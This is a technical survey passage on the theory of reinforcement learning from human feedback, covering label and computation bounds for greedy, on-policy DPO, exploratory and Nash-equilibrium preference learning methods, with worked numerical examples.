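A greedy learner uses the tilted policy for its current estimate unchanged, and its sampling is still random because that policy is random. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a version that draws one response of each pair from this policy and the other from π_ref. The proof uses the tilt formula to handle π_s, which is not sampled. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula keeps every candidate policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref, so data from π_ref cover all the candidates up to that factor. The resulting regret is of order e^(1/β)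 · E · log(MT/δ).

The same argument works for logged pairs, with no pessimism. When π_ref generated the log, maximum likelihood followed by tilting is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(M/δ)/ε.

The factor in front of log(M/δ)/ε is about 121 at β = 1 and 80 billion at β = 0.1. Because the factor is so large, the theorem doesn't contradict the failures that led Huang and colleagues to χPO. In their four-response example, plain DPO goes badly wrong on the first prompt only when n is below e^(1/(2β)), and the greedy guarantee starts at far larger n.

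*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether the exponential factor e^(1/β) in its regret bound is necessary. The two-response problem used for the passive exploration lower bound gives a partial answer for the online learner. A greedy learner also starts at π_ref there and can stay at it until the good response appears, losing at least 1/8 per round. With constant probability, its regret reaches at least e^(1/(8β))/16. The exponent in the upper bound might be reduced from 1/β, but the exponential dependence on 1/β cannot be removed. In the paper's simulation, with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimism. However, e^(1/β) is only 2.7 at β = 1, so the simulation could hardly have shown the problem.

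Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. With observed rewards, their greedy learner has regret of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(MT/δ).

The proof uses every earlier round as evidence about the current policy. Any two tilted policies differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β), so the squared error in round t is at most about e^(2/β) · log(M)/t. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to preference labels.

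An example shows why the eluder dimension can drop out of the bound. Suppose there are a million responses, π_ref samples each with equal probability, and exactly one has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. The class contains a million candidate rewards, one for each possible location of the good response. Its eluder dimension is about a million, since ruling out one location barely narrows down the rest, while log M is only about 14. At β = 0.2, even the optimal policy seldom produces the good response, and a learner that never finds it loses about 0.00003 per round. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy nearly always produces it, and the same learner loses about 0.31 per round. Strong regularisation makes search unnecessary because finding a rare response then improves the objective very little. Greedy sampling has the better of the two bounds when e^(2/β) is below E, which here means β above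 about 0.14.

| Method | Feedback | Exploration bonus | Labels for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms of T | Factor due to β at 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | Rewards | Yes | E · log(M)/(βε) | 1; 2; 10 |
| Two-stage sampling | Preferences | No | e^(R_max) · log(M) · ( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) | First stage 1; 4; 100. Second stage 1; 2; 10 |
| Greedy, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Preferences | No | e^(1/β) · E · log(M)/ε | 2.7; 7.4; 22,000 |
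| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | Rewards | No | e^(2/β) · log(M)/(βε) | 7.4; 109; 4.9 billion |

A coverage assumption can replace the exponential factor. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model with d features that also allows cyclic preferences. Their greedy learner has regret of order d⁴(log T)²/(β · C_min), and never more than order d²√(T/C_min), where the constant C_min is larger when the available responses cover the feature space better. They also show that any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence, makes the loss quadratic in the estimation error, so the χ² term in χPO would also work.

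### Finding the best response

All these bounds require the learner to match the full distribution π⋆, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, requires only that the fitted reward rank the right response first. Kang assumes that every reward in the class scores its best response above all others by at least a fixed margin. A reward that ranks the wrong response first must then differ detectably from the true reward, and the probability that maximum likelihood selects such a reward falls exponentially with the number of labels. With logged pairs from π_ref, about log(1/ε) comparisons suffice for an expected loss of ε. Online, the total loss over all rounds stays bounded however long training continues.

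The constant in the online bound can be very large, however. If B limits the size of the rewards after subtracting their average under π_ref, the bound on the total loss grows like e^(8B/β) for pairwise comparisons. At B = 1/2 and β = 0.1 this is about 2 × 10^17. The bound for logged pairs has no such factor. It appears in the online bound because the proof uses only the fact that each policy stays within a fixed factor of π_ref, which in effect treats new labels as a diluted version of the log. The result therefore helps to explain why greedy methods work, but it can't explain why online labels would be better than logged ones. The loss measure also ignores the rewards of the responses sampled during learning, so it is of little use for judging a system whose users read those responses.

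### How on-policy DPO improves its own coverage

Kim and colleagues do address that comparison. Their policies reweight π_ref by e^(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ is a known d-dimensional feature vector of length at most 1 and θ is a weight vector of length at most R. Since θ is the reward weights divided by β, the reward range is at most 2βR. The algorithm uses no exploration bonus. In each of K rounds, it draws n fresh pairs from its current policy, has them labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on those pairs alone, with π_ref fixed.

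Coverage here is defined using features instead of individual responses. Let Cov(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of responses sampled from π. The coverage coefficient of π is the smallest C for which Cov(π⋆) is at most C · Cov(π) in every direction. Let C(r) be the largest coverage coefficient among policies whose weights lie within distance r of θ⋆, the weights of π⋆. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r) and can be much smaller.

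If the current weights are within r_k of θ⋆, then with high probability the next ones are within r_{k+1}, where for ordinary Euclidean distance

r_{k+1}² = a · C(r_k)/n, with a = 52 · e^(4βR) · d · log(9βRn/δ) / (λβ²).

Here λ is the smallest variance that π⋆ gives to the features in any direction, and the step requires r_{k+1} to be no larger than R or 1/(2β). Reducing the distance to θ⋆ also lowers C, so the next n labels are more informative than the last n.

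A numerical example of the effect uses R = 5, β = 0.2 and a coverage coefficient C(r) = 10,000^(r/5), which rises from 1 at distance 0 to 10,000 at distance 5. The example replaces a with R² = 25, which drops the constants, and each batch has 40,000 pairs.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.031 |
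| 4 | 0.031 | 1.06 | 0.026 |

Three rounds, or 120,000 labels, bring the distance below 0.05. A fourth round can add little coverage, and the remaining distance is the sampling noise of a single batch.

The main theorem makes this precise. Pick any shrinkage factor q between 0 and 1, and let

ξ = 52 · e^(4βR) · d · log(9βRKn/δ) / (λq²n).

If n is large enough that ξ is at most of order 1/C(R), then with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy satisfies

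KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ max( e²ξ/β², R²q^(2K) ).

The second term falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The first is the noise of one batch and doesn't contain the initial coverage.

The batches can differ in size. A batch must be large when coverage is poor, to make any progress, and near the end, for precision, but batches in between can be smaller. In the example, batches of 40,000, 10,000 and about 25,000 also reach 0.05, for a total of about 75,000. Kim and colleagues prove that if C(r) grows faster than r², a schedule with shrinking batches and one final batch needs about as many labels as a single round of the basic version.

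With the real constants included, the condition on ξ requires roughly 400 billion pairs per round for d = 10, λ = 1/10, βR = 1, q = 1/2, seven rounds and δ = 0.05, even if its unstated constant is 1.

### A lower bound for pairs from π_ref

A learner with logged pairs cannot improve its coverage, and Kim and colleagues prove that it therefore needs more labels, whatever method it uses. Their construction has one prompt and d responses, each with its own feature. The target π⋆ is nearly uniform, while π_ref puts almost all its probability on one response and about e^(−R) on each of the others. Each rare response appears in about 2n/e^R of the n pairs. Ignoring factors of β, any estimate of its weight has an error of order √(e^R/n), and the d errors add up to d√(e^R/n).

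In this example the coverage coefficient is about e^R if one measures distance by the sum of absolute errors. The theorem states that for every estimator based on n pairs from π_ref, some target in the construction gives an expected error of at least order

d · √( C(R)/n ).

It also gives a lower bound on the expected KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂), of order C(R)/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller. A similar bound holds for Euclidean distance. Earlier lower bounds, such as the one for passive exploration, concerned the time before the first useful sample. This one also covers the time afterwards, when DPO on logged preferences does make progress.

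When rewards are bounded, so that β is about 1/R, and d is at most polynomial in R, the comparison becomes:

- A learner with pairs from π_ref needs at least order C(R)/ε² of them to bring the distance to θ⋆ down to ε.
- On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε), up to further logarithms.

With a coverage of 10,000, a radius of 5 and ε = 0.05, and with constants and the remaining logarithms dropped, that is 4 million logged pairs. Online, R²/ε² is 10,000 and C(R) · log(R/ε) is about 46,000, so about 46,000 labels suffice. (The recursion above gave a larger figure because it kept the requirement that the first update reach a distance of 2.5.)

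Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, because the coverage is multiplied by log(1/ε) online and by 1/ε² with logged preferences. The total saving is more modest, about 87-fold in the example. It never exceeds about C(R)/R², which is 400 here, because the online total also grows like 1/ε² for very small ε.

The 1/ε² in these formulas is consistent with the faster rates under a fixed penalty because ε now measures distance between weights. The shortfall in J_β is at most β times the squared distance, or 0.0005 in the example. Rewriting R²/ε² in terms of this shortfall, with R = 1/β, gives 1/(β × shortfall), the same as in the second stage of the two-stage method. In both analyses, coverage adds to the number of online samples needed for precision. The newer analysis uses ordinary DPO updates and includes a lower bound showing that a log from π_ref can't match the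 online result.

### The cost of the first batch

The theorem requires every batch to be larger than the initial coverage coefficient, up to the other factors. C(R) can be exponential in R, and for bounded rewards R is about 1/β, so the first batch can be exponential in 1/β. The result is therefore consistent with the exponential lower bound for passive exploration. On-policy sampling does not reduce the number of samples needed to find a response that π_ref almost never generates. It only keeps poor coverage from adding to the samples needed for each further gain in accuracy.

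The two-response problem allows a direct check of the theorem against the lower bound. The condition on ξ makes n at least of order C(R)/λ, which by the definition of coverage is never less than the inverse of the smallest feature variance under π_ref. If the two responses have features 0 and 1, that variance is p(1 − p), so at β = 0.01 the theorem requires at least 268,000 pairs in the first batch. In the lower bound, online DPO waits for up to 134,000 rounds with two responses each, or 134,000 pairs. The two results agree up to a factor of two, before the theorem's constants are included.

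Large batches also prevent the opposite failure, in which a single label that favours the inferior response by chance shifts the policy towards that response and loses the coverage that π_ref had. When π_ref generates both responses equally often, a first batch of 200 pairs contains about 100 direct comparisons between them. At a reward gap of 1/2, the probability that the inferior response wins a majority of these comparisons is below 1%.

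The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Linear softmax policies.** The features are known and stay fixed during training.
- **Realizability.** Some θ of length at most R gives π⋆ exactly.
- **Well-spread features.** λ must be positive, and it is never larger than about 1/d, so the factor d/λ is at least of order d². It becomes very small when π⋆ almost always writes the same response. A batch from a policy near π⋆ then contains few informative pairs, and the algorithm has thrown the earlier ones away.
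- **Exact labels.** The labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward. If it has other preferences, the policy converges to those.
- **Bounded rewards.** The comparison with logged pairs takes βR to be about 1. In general, the number of labels contains e^(4βR), which is e^(2R_max) when the reward range is as wide as R allows.

There is also a mild condition on how C(r) grows, which a learner can always satisfy by using e^(2r) as the coverage bound.

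A related result separates the benefit of on-policy sampling from that of new labels. In this setting, a fixed reward model scores the responses, and the policy learns from the differences in score instead of from wins and losses. The scores have no random noise, so the error in each round falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Kim and colleagues prove this for general function classes, under another growth condition on coverage. More sampling cannot reduce the error below that of the reward model.

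### Two rounds with a designed sample

The dependence on π_ref disappears if the learner may choose some responses deliberately. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they compute before training from the features alone. Their method builds on the experimental-design theorem that also bounded Λ² for well-chosen logged pairs. For any set of d-dimensional features that spans the space, some distribution over the set keeps the variance of every prediction to at most d times the noise variance of one observation, divided by the sample size.

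Preferences require an extra step because a label gives information only about the difference between two responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, the construction first finds the distribution over responses that best covers the differences from that distribution's own average. It then chooses how often to use each prompt, favouring those with informative differences. The variance factor is then at most d² for every prompt and response.

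Two rounds of DPO then suffice. The designed half of the first batch makes the first estimate accurate in every direction, so the policy built from it covers π⋆ well. The on-policy half of the second batch makes the estimate accurate on the responses that π⋆ actually writes. For bounded rewards and ε at most of order 1/d, each round needs about

d · R²/ε²

pairs, up to logarithms. The error ε is now a distance weighted by Cov(π⋆), which counts mistakes only to the extent that they affect the responses of π⋆. With d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.05, that is 100,000 pairs per round, and the number stays the same if the initial coverage coefficient rises from 10,000 to 10 million. Neither C(R) nor λ appears. The exploratory method of Xiong and colleagues also avoids both, but it needs a number of rounds proportional to d and must recompute its second policy after each one.

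In the two-response problem, the design samples each response half the time, so the good response appears in the first few pairs. This is exploration, but the learner plans it all in advance and adds no bonus to the loss. Because the designed half can be collected beforehand, the lower bound for logged preferences applies to logs from π_ref but not to every log. A developer who already had that half would need new labels only for the on-policy half. Computing the design, however, requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt.

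## Computing the policies the theorems call for, 2024 to 2026

The theorems for XPO and SE-POPO assume that the learner exactly minimises a loss over its whole policy class after every label. They bound the number of labels needed, but not the time this minimisation takes. Kim and colleagues call the objectives of exploratory methods "complex, often impractical", and the difficulty arises even with the simplest policies.

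### Why XPO's loss is hard to minimise

Suppose the reward is linear in d features. The candidate policies are then π_θ(y) = π_ref(y) e^(θ·φ(y)/β) / Z(θ), where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a single prompt, XPO's loss after t rounds is, up to a constant,

−Σ log σ(θ·z_i) + (α/β) Σ θ·φ(y′_i) − αt log Z(θ),

where z_i is the winner's features minus the loser's in round i. The first sum is the DPO loss. Z cancels from it, which leaves a convex function, one that never curves downwards. The second sum is linear. But log Z is also convex, so subtracting it adds downward curvature. The second derivative of the whole loss in a direction u is

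Σ σ′(θ·z_i) (u·z_i)² − (αt/β²) · Var_{π_θ}(u·φ).

The loss is convex if the labelled pairs vary enough in every direction to outweigh the variance term, which they do for large β. XPO sets α in proportion to β, so the factor α/β² shrinks like 1/β. If β is also above R_max, no candidate policy makes a response more than e times as likely as π_ref does, so the pairs, half of whose responses come from π_ref, cover all the variance. Xie and colleagues note that the loss becomes convex once β is at least of order R_max. With regularisation that strong, however, the best policy hardly differs from π_ref and there is little to explore. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as β approaches zero, which is the case XPO was designed for.

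In the two-response problem, gradient descent starts where the loss is almost flat. Let θ be the reward gap by which a policy rates the rare response above the common one, and let p be the rare response's probability under π_ref. Before the first direct comparison, the DPO loss is constant, and the rest of the loss is −αt log(1 − p + p·e^(θ/β)). This function is concave and is lowest at the largest θ allowed, as optimism requires, but its slope is proportional to the probability that π_θ gives to the rare response. At β = 0.01 and θ = 0, the starting point, the slope is 268,000 times smaller than its eventual value. If the learner has to estimate the slope by sampling from its current policy, it needs about 268,000 samples to see the rare response once. Optimism therefore removes the need to search for the rare response by collecting labels, but the optimiser still has to search for it by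 sampling.

A local minimum can also trap the learner later. Suppose it has compared the rare response with the common one 100 times, and the rare one has won 38. With α = 0.0025, the loss has one minimum at θ = −0.49, with value 66.4, and another at θ = 0.53, with value 69.0. Between them the loss rises to 70.8. An exact minimiser chooses the first minimum and abandons the rare response. A learner that continues training from its earlier, optimistic policy stops at the second and keeps writing the rare response, even though it is worse. More labels don't help if the win rate stays at 38%, because both parts of the loss grow in proportion to t. The second minimum disappears at the α in XPO's theorem, which is roughly a hundred times smaller, but developers usually tune such settings by experiment.

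A learner could try every value of a single parameter, but a concave loss over d parameters, each between −1 and 1, has its minimum at one of 2^d corners. SE-POPO passes its bonus through σ, but this does not make the loss convex.

### Older optimistic algorithms

Earlier optimistic algorithms for general function classes had to search through every hypothesis that fitted the data. Xie and colleagues describe the resulting optimisation problems as non-convex, non-differentiable and constrained. XPO's loss is at least differentiable, so developers can try to minimise it with ordinary training.

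They cite three papers, which rest on different hypotheses, as evidence that the older approach is intractable. Dann and colleagues proved in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (2018) that one such algorithm, OLIVE, has to solve an NP-hard problem even when a table can list every state. The hypothesis here is that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. The result applies only to OLIVE, since other algorithms handle small tables easily.

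*Computational-Statistical Gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers tasks with several steps, deterministic transitions and optimal values that are linear in known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to learn such tasks, but Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. *Exploration Is Harder Than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) instead relies on the cryptographic assumption that no algorithm can efficiently learn a parity function from noisy examples.

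None of these results assumes the learner starts with a pre-trained model that sometimes produces good responses. Such a model might make the search easier.

### Counting calls to the model

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures computation by the number of responses the learner samples. The learner knows neither π_ref nor the features in advance. Each call to a sampling oracle returns one response and its features. A weak oracle samples only from π_ref, while a strong oracle samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses. The paper counts labels separately. In the main analysis a label is a numerical reward, and the learner may leave a sampled response unlabelled.

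Let C be the single-policy concentrability of π⋆, which is at most e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. Foster and colleagues prove that for some problems with Y possible responses, any algorithm either uses at least Y/8 labels or makes at least order

min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

calls, even with the strong oracle.

The example has one prompt. The reference policy π_ref produces a single good response with a small probability q and otherwise a worthless one. The good response's feature vector is an unknown direction θ⋆ of length 1, and every other response has features of zero. Finding the good response takes order Y labels if responses are labelled one at a time, or about 1/q calls if they are sampled from π_ref. The remaining option is to guess θ and sample from π_θ. A random direction has an inner product above β with θ⋆ with probability at most about e^(−β²d/2), and any smaller inner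 product makes the good response at most e times as likely as under π_ref. With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000 features, the bound is about 22,000 calls. With β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, it is about 7 × 10^10.

The theorem needs no unproved hypothesis, because it counts oracle calls rather than steps of computation. It requires many features, however. In the two-response problem, d is 1, and a learner with the strong oracle finds the good response by trying θ = 1 and θ = −1. Unlike the oracle, real language models also return the probability of each response they write. Foster and colleagues say a similar bound may be harder to prove with that information.

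Kim and colleagues cite this theorem as a lower bound on samples for both online and offline learners, which is accurate for sampled responses but not for labels.

### How labels can escape the cost of coverage

A learner can sample many responses while requesting few labels, because it can inspect a response without having it labelled. In the early rounds of the two-response problem, online DPO requests labels for pairs of identical responses. A learner that skipped these pairs would sample just as many responses but request almost no labels until the good response appeared.

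SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, extends this rule to responses with similar features. In its first phase, it draws many pairs from π_ref for each prompt. As before, let z be the difference in features within a pair and V the matrix built from the pairs already labelled. The learner requests labels for a pair only if its uncertainty √(zᵀV⁻¹z) exceeds a threshold ν, and then moves to the next prompt. By the determinant argument, at most about d/ν² pairs pass, however many the learner draws. Drawing more pairs therefore makes the labelled pairs less likely to miss responses that π⋆ would produce, without raising the label count.

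In the second phase the learner fits a linear reward by least squares, which is a convex problem. It draws one response y′ from π_ref and another, y, from a tilted policy, then requests rewards for both. The tilt uses the estimated reward gap between y and y′, but sets it to zero wherever the uncertainty is above ν. The learner samples from the tilted policy by drawing responses from π_ref and accepting each with a probability proportional to its tilt, which takes about as many draws as the largest density ratio. Without the truncation, an overestimated reward on an unfamiliar response could make that ratio far larger than C. With ν set so that the remaining errors are at most about β, the ratio stays within a constant factor of C for most prompts.

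Up to constants and logarithms, an error of ε takes

R_max² · d² / (β · min(ε, β)) labels and C · (R_max²/β²) · (number of labels)² calls.

With d = 10, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 labels regardless of coverage. The formula gives 10^11 calls if C is 10, and 2 × 10^14 if C is 22,000, the largest value possible here. The dependence on C matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors, but those factors alone make the guarantee impractical. The learner also needs about a million prompts, and every response from the finished policy takes about C more draws, so poor coverage still adds compute after training.

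| Method, for linear rewards observed directly | Do labels grow with C? | Work between labels | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Yes | Convex minimisation | About one per label |
| XPO | No | Non-convex minimisation | About one per label, plus any that the minimisation needs |
| SpannerSampling | No | Least squares | Proportional to C |

Switching SpannerSampling to preference labels only requires replacing least squares with a DPO-style loss, but it multiplies the number of labels needed by a factor exponential in R_max.

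### Exploring only with policies from the class

SpannerSampling's truncated policies are not of the form π_θ. XPO and online DPO always sample from some π_θ, which Foster and colleagues call proper exploration. They prove, under a hypothesis discussed below, that no proper algorithm can both use a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and run in time polynomial in d, e^(1/β) and 1/ε. Since C is at most e^(1/β) here, allowing the running time to grow polynomially with C would not be enough. The result would also apply to any learner that adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss and samples from the policies it fits.

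The proof encodes a logic problem, Max-k-DNF, in the features. Each clause in Max-k-DNF prescribes values for up to k true-or-false variables, and the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Foster and colleagues turn each clause into a response and add a null response, which π_ref produces with probability 1 − e^(−1/β). The signs of θ represent an assignment of the variables. If the assignment satisfies a clause, the tilt can raise that response's weight by a factor of e^(1/β), just enough to offset its rarity. If even one variable is wrong, the weight falls short by a factor of at least e^(1/(βk)). A policy π_θ therefore has a substantial chance of producing a non-null response only if the signs of θ satisfy a good share of the clauses.

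To find an approximate solution to Max-k-DNF, one runs the learner and answers every request for a reward with 0. These answers are correct as long as the learner draws only null responses, and its final policy must then give a good assignment. If at some point it has a real chance of drawing another response, the θ it is using already gives a good assignment. A fast learner that needs few labels would therefore find good approximate solutions, though the approximation worsens as the number of labels grows.

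### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Foster and colleagues' proof of this theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment makes a formula of three-variable clauses true, and the hypothesis is that every randomised algorithm for it needs time exponential in the size of the formula. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time for n variables as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. Both algorithms are deterministic, but they also refute the randomised hypothesis, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomised algorithm that doesn't use its random numbers. The theorem on proper exploration, as stated, therefore depends on a false assumption.

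OpenAI's algorithm has not made XPO's loss easy to minimise. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The proof by Foster and colleagues also supports a stronger conclusion than they draw. It sets 1/β to order (log d)³, and the formulas it builds from a 3-SAT instance of size n have about 2^((log n)²) clauses. Tracing the running times through the reduction shows that a proper learner of the excluded kind would solve 3-SAT in randomised time 2^(O((log n)³)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. The new algorithms are much slower, because their exponent is still almost proportional to n. The impossibility result therefore holds under the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT has no randomised algorithm this fast.

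The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP and NP ≠ RP remain plausible. The older theorems of Dann and colleagues and of Kane and colleagues rest on these assumptions, so they are still supported. Kane and colleagues also proved a second bound, but it assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which no longer holds. The assumption about noisy parities does not depend on that hypothesis.

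### Searching token by token

Coverage of whole responses can be extremely poor even when every token is well covered. If π⋆ makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as π_ref does, C is about 10^30, but the largest ratio for a single token is 2. MTSS, a second algorithm from Foster and colleagues, makes a number of calls that is polynomial in the token-level ratio. It works backwards from the last token and samples continuations of partial responses, which any language model allows. The number of labels it uses is polynomial in the number of features, the length of the response and 1/ε.

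MTSS assumes that π⋆ multiplies each next-token probability by the exponential of a linear function of known features, then normalises. A linear reward does not guarantee this form, because the best next token depends on a sum over everything that could follow it. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept. Both of their algorithms need fixed features, so they leave open how to choose informative responses for a transformer that learns its features during training.

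## Preferences that no reward explains, 2024 to 2026

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that a hidden reward determines the labels, but some preferences fit no reward. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

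Preferences without a cycle can also violate the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model the odds multiply, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C exactly 90% of the time.

A reward model fitted to the cycle depends on which pairs are in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, maximum likelihood gives every response the same reward and DPO returns π_ref. If the data contain only A–B and B–C pairs, the fitted model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when C actually beats A 67% of the time. An online learner samples its own pairs, so its result depends on how it samples. Theorems that assume realizability don't cover this case.

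*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bradley–Terry reward model with a model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner, both trained from the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same data. On reasoning questions the second model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%, while in three other categories they differed by less than two points. Reading two answers side by side may make mistakes easier to spot, so the gap on reasoning doesn't show that the labels contain cycles.

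### A policy that no opponent beats

In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. But a policy that writes each response a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. A policy of this kind, which no opponent beats more than half the time, replaces the highest-reward policy. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the labeller picks the winner. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the minimax theorem guarantees such a policy exists if policies can randomise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin were the first to state the RLHF problem this way.

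Let P(π ≻ π′) be the average rate at which π beats π′. With a KL penalty on both players, the payoff to π is

J_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty makes the equilibrium π⋆ unique, and it satisfies

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π⋆)/β).

This is the exponential tilt from the reward-based theory, with the reward replaced by the win rate against π⋆. π⋆ appears on both sides, so the formula doesn't give it directly.

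This target differs from the earlier one even when a reward exists. A reward gap of 1 between two responses gives the better one a win rate of 73%, so the tilt now uses a gap of 0.23 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the better response's odds by about 10, whereas the reward objective multiplies them by about 22,000.

The shortfall of a policy π is the highest payoff an opponent can get against it, minus 1/2. The duality gap is the highest payoff against π minus the lowest payoff of π, which by symmetry is twice the shortfall. Always writing A in the cycle has a shortfall of 1/6 and a duality gap of 1/3, ignoring the KL terms. Below, ε is a bound on the shortfall, and regret is the sum of shortfalls over the rounds.

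*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that a simple iterative method approaches π⋆. After t updates, the KL divergence from π⋆ to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(t + 1)), so reaching a divergence of 0.01 at β = 0.1 takes up to 80,000 updates. The proof assumes that the learner already knows every win probability, so this result concerns computation.

### Learning the game from requested labels

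Ye and colleagues proved the first bounds on the number of labels for the KL-regularised game. They assume a class of N candidate preference functions that contains the true one, and every candidate must satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner fits a preference function P̂ to all labels so far by maximum likelihood and computes the equilibrium π_t of the game under P̂.
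2. It chooses a second policy, the "enhancer", whose win rate against π_t is as uncertain as possible.
3. It collects m labelled pairs, each with one response from π_t and one from the enhancer.

To measure uncertainty about two policies, the learner compares P̂ with each candidate P. It divides their disagreement about the two policies by their total disagreement on earlier pairs, and the uncertainty is the largest such ratio. This is high when some P agrees closely with P̂ on past data but disagrees about the two policies. The eluder coefficient E, which is related to the eluder dimension, is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over all rounds, with each term capped at 1.

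The proof resembles the one for the exploratory policy of Xiong and colleagues. Under P̂, no opponent gets more than 1/2 against π_t. If some opponent does better under the true preferences, the excess can come only from the error of P̂ for that pair of policies, because the KL terms are the same in both games. The uncertainty is at least as large for the enhancer as for this opponent, so the enhancer's uncertainty limits the error. Over T = 2E rounds the squared uncertainties add up to at most E, so in at least one round the squared uncertainty is 1/2 or less. In that round P̂ is about as accurate against every opponent as on the data it was fitted to.

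With probability at least 1 − δ, some π_t then has a shortfall of at most ε if

T ≈ 2E and m = 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε².

The total is about 72E² · log(2TN/δ)/ε² labels, with no factor that depends on β. For E = 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this means 20 rounds of about 740,000 pairs each.

The algorithm is hard to run because both policies come from searches over all policies. The first requires solving a game whose payoffs come from a neural network. The second also requires a search over preference functions, and nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a large network. In their implementation, Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by self-play and replace the enhancer with the winner of a tournament among four responses from π_t. Like the best-of-eight sampling that Xiong and colleagues used, the tournament seldom finds very rare responses.

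### Logged preferences must cover the opponents

Ye and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic learner with n logged pairs, which assumes the worst opponent and the worst preference function that fits the data. About 32C · log(N/δ)/ε² labels suffice, where C measures how well the log covers comparisons between π⋆ and every possible opponent. Good coverage can be very hard to achieve for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, with seven and two billion parameters.

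Huang and colleagues proved that coverage of π⋆ alone is not enough in the game without a KL penalty. The reason is visible in two games with three responses:

| Comparison | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Each wins half the time | Each wins half the time |
| A against C | C always wins | A wins 75% of the time |
| B against C | B wins 75% of the time | C always wins |

Suppose π_ref writes A half the time and B half the time, and never writes C. In game 1 no opponent beats the policy that always writes B, and in game 2 none beats the policy that always writes A. Both policies have a single-policy concentrability of only 2. But the log contains only A and B, which tie in both games, so no learner can distinguish the games from logged pairs, however many it has. The safest policy writes each response a third of the time, and in either game some opponent still beats it 58%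 of the time.

If a reward explained the preferences, the same log would be enough to match either policy, because A and B would have equal rewards. Always writing A would then be as good as always writing B, whatever the reward of C. In a game, the quality of B depends on its results against C, even though the best policy never writes C. An online learner can find out whether A or B is better by requesting a few comparisons between A and C.

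The theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to every algorithm and every n. There are two games with the same log and a concentrability of at most 2. In at least one of them, the strongest opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average. In terms of their duality gap, which uses payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is 1/8.

A KL penalty weakens the result because it applies to the opponent too. If π_ref writes C with probability q, adding C to the opponent's options raises its payoff by at most about β · q · e^(1/β). Responses much rarer than e^(−1/β) therefore hardly matter. That threshold is about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 but one in 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02, so for small β the log still has to cover extremely rare opposing responses.

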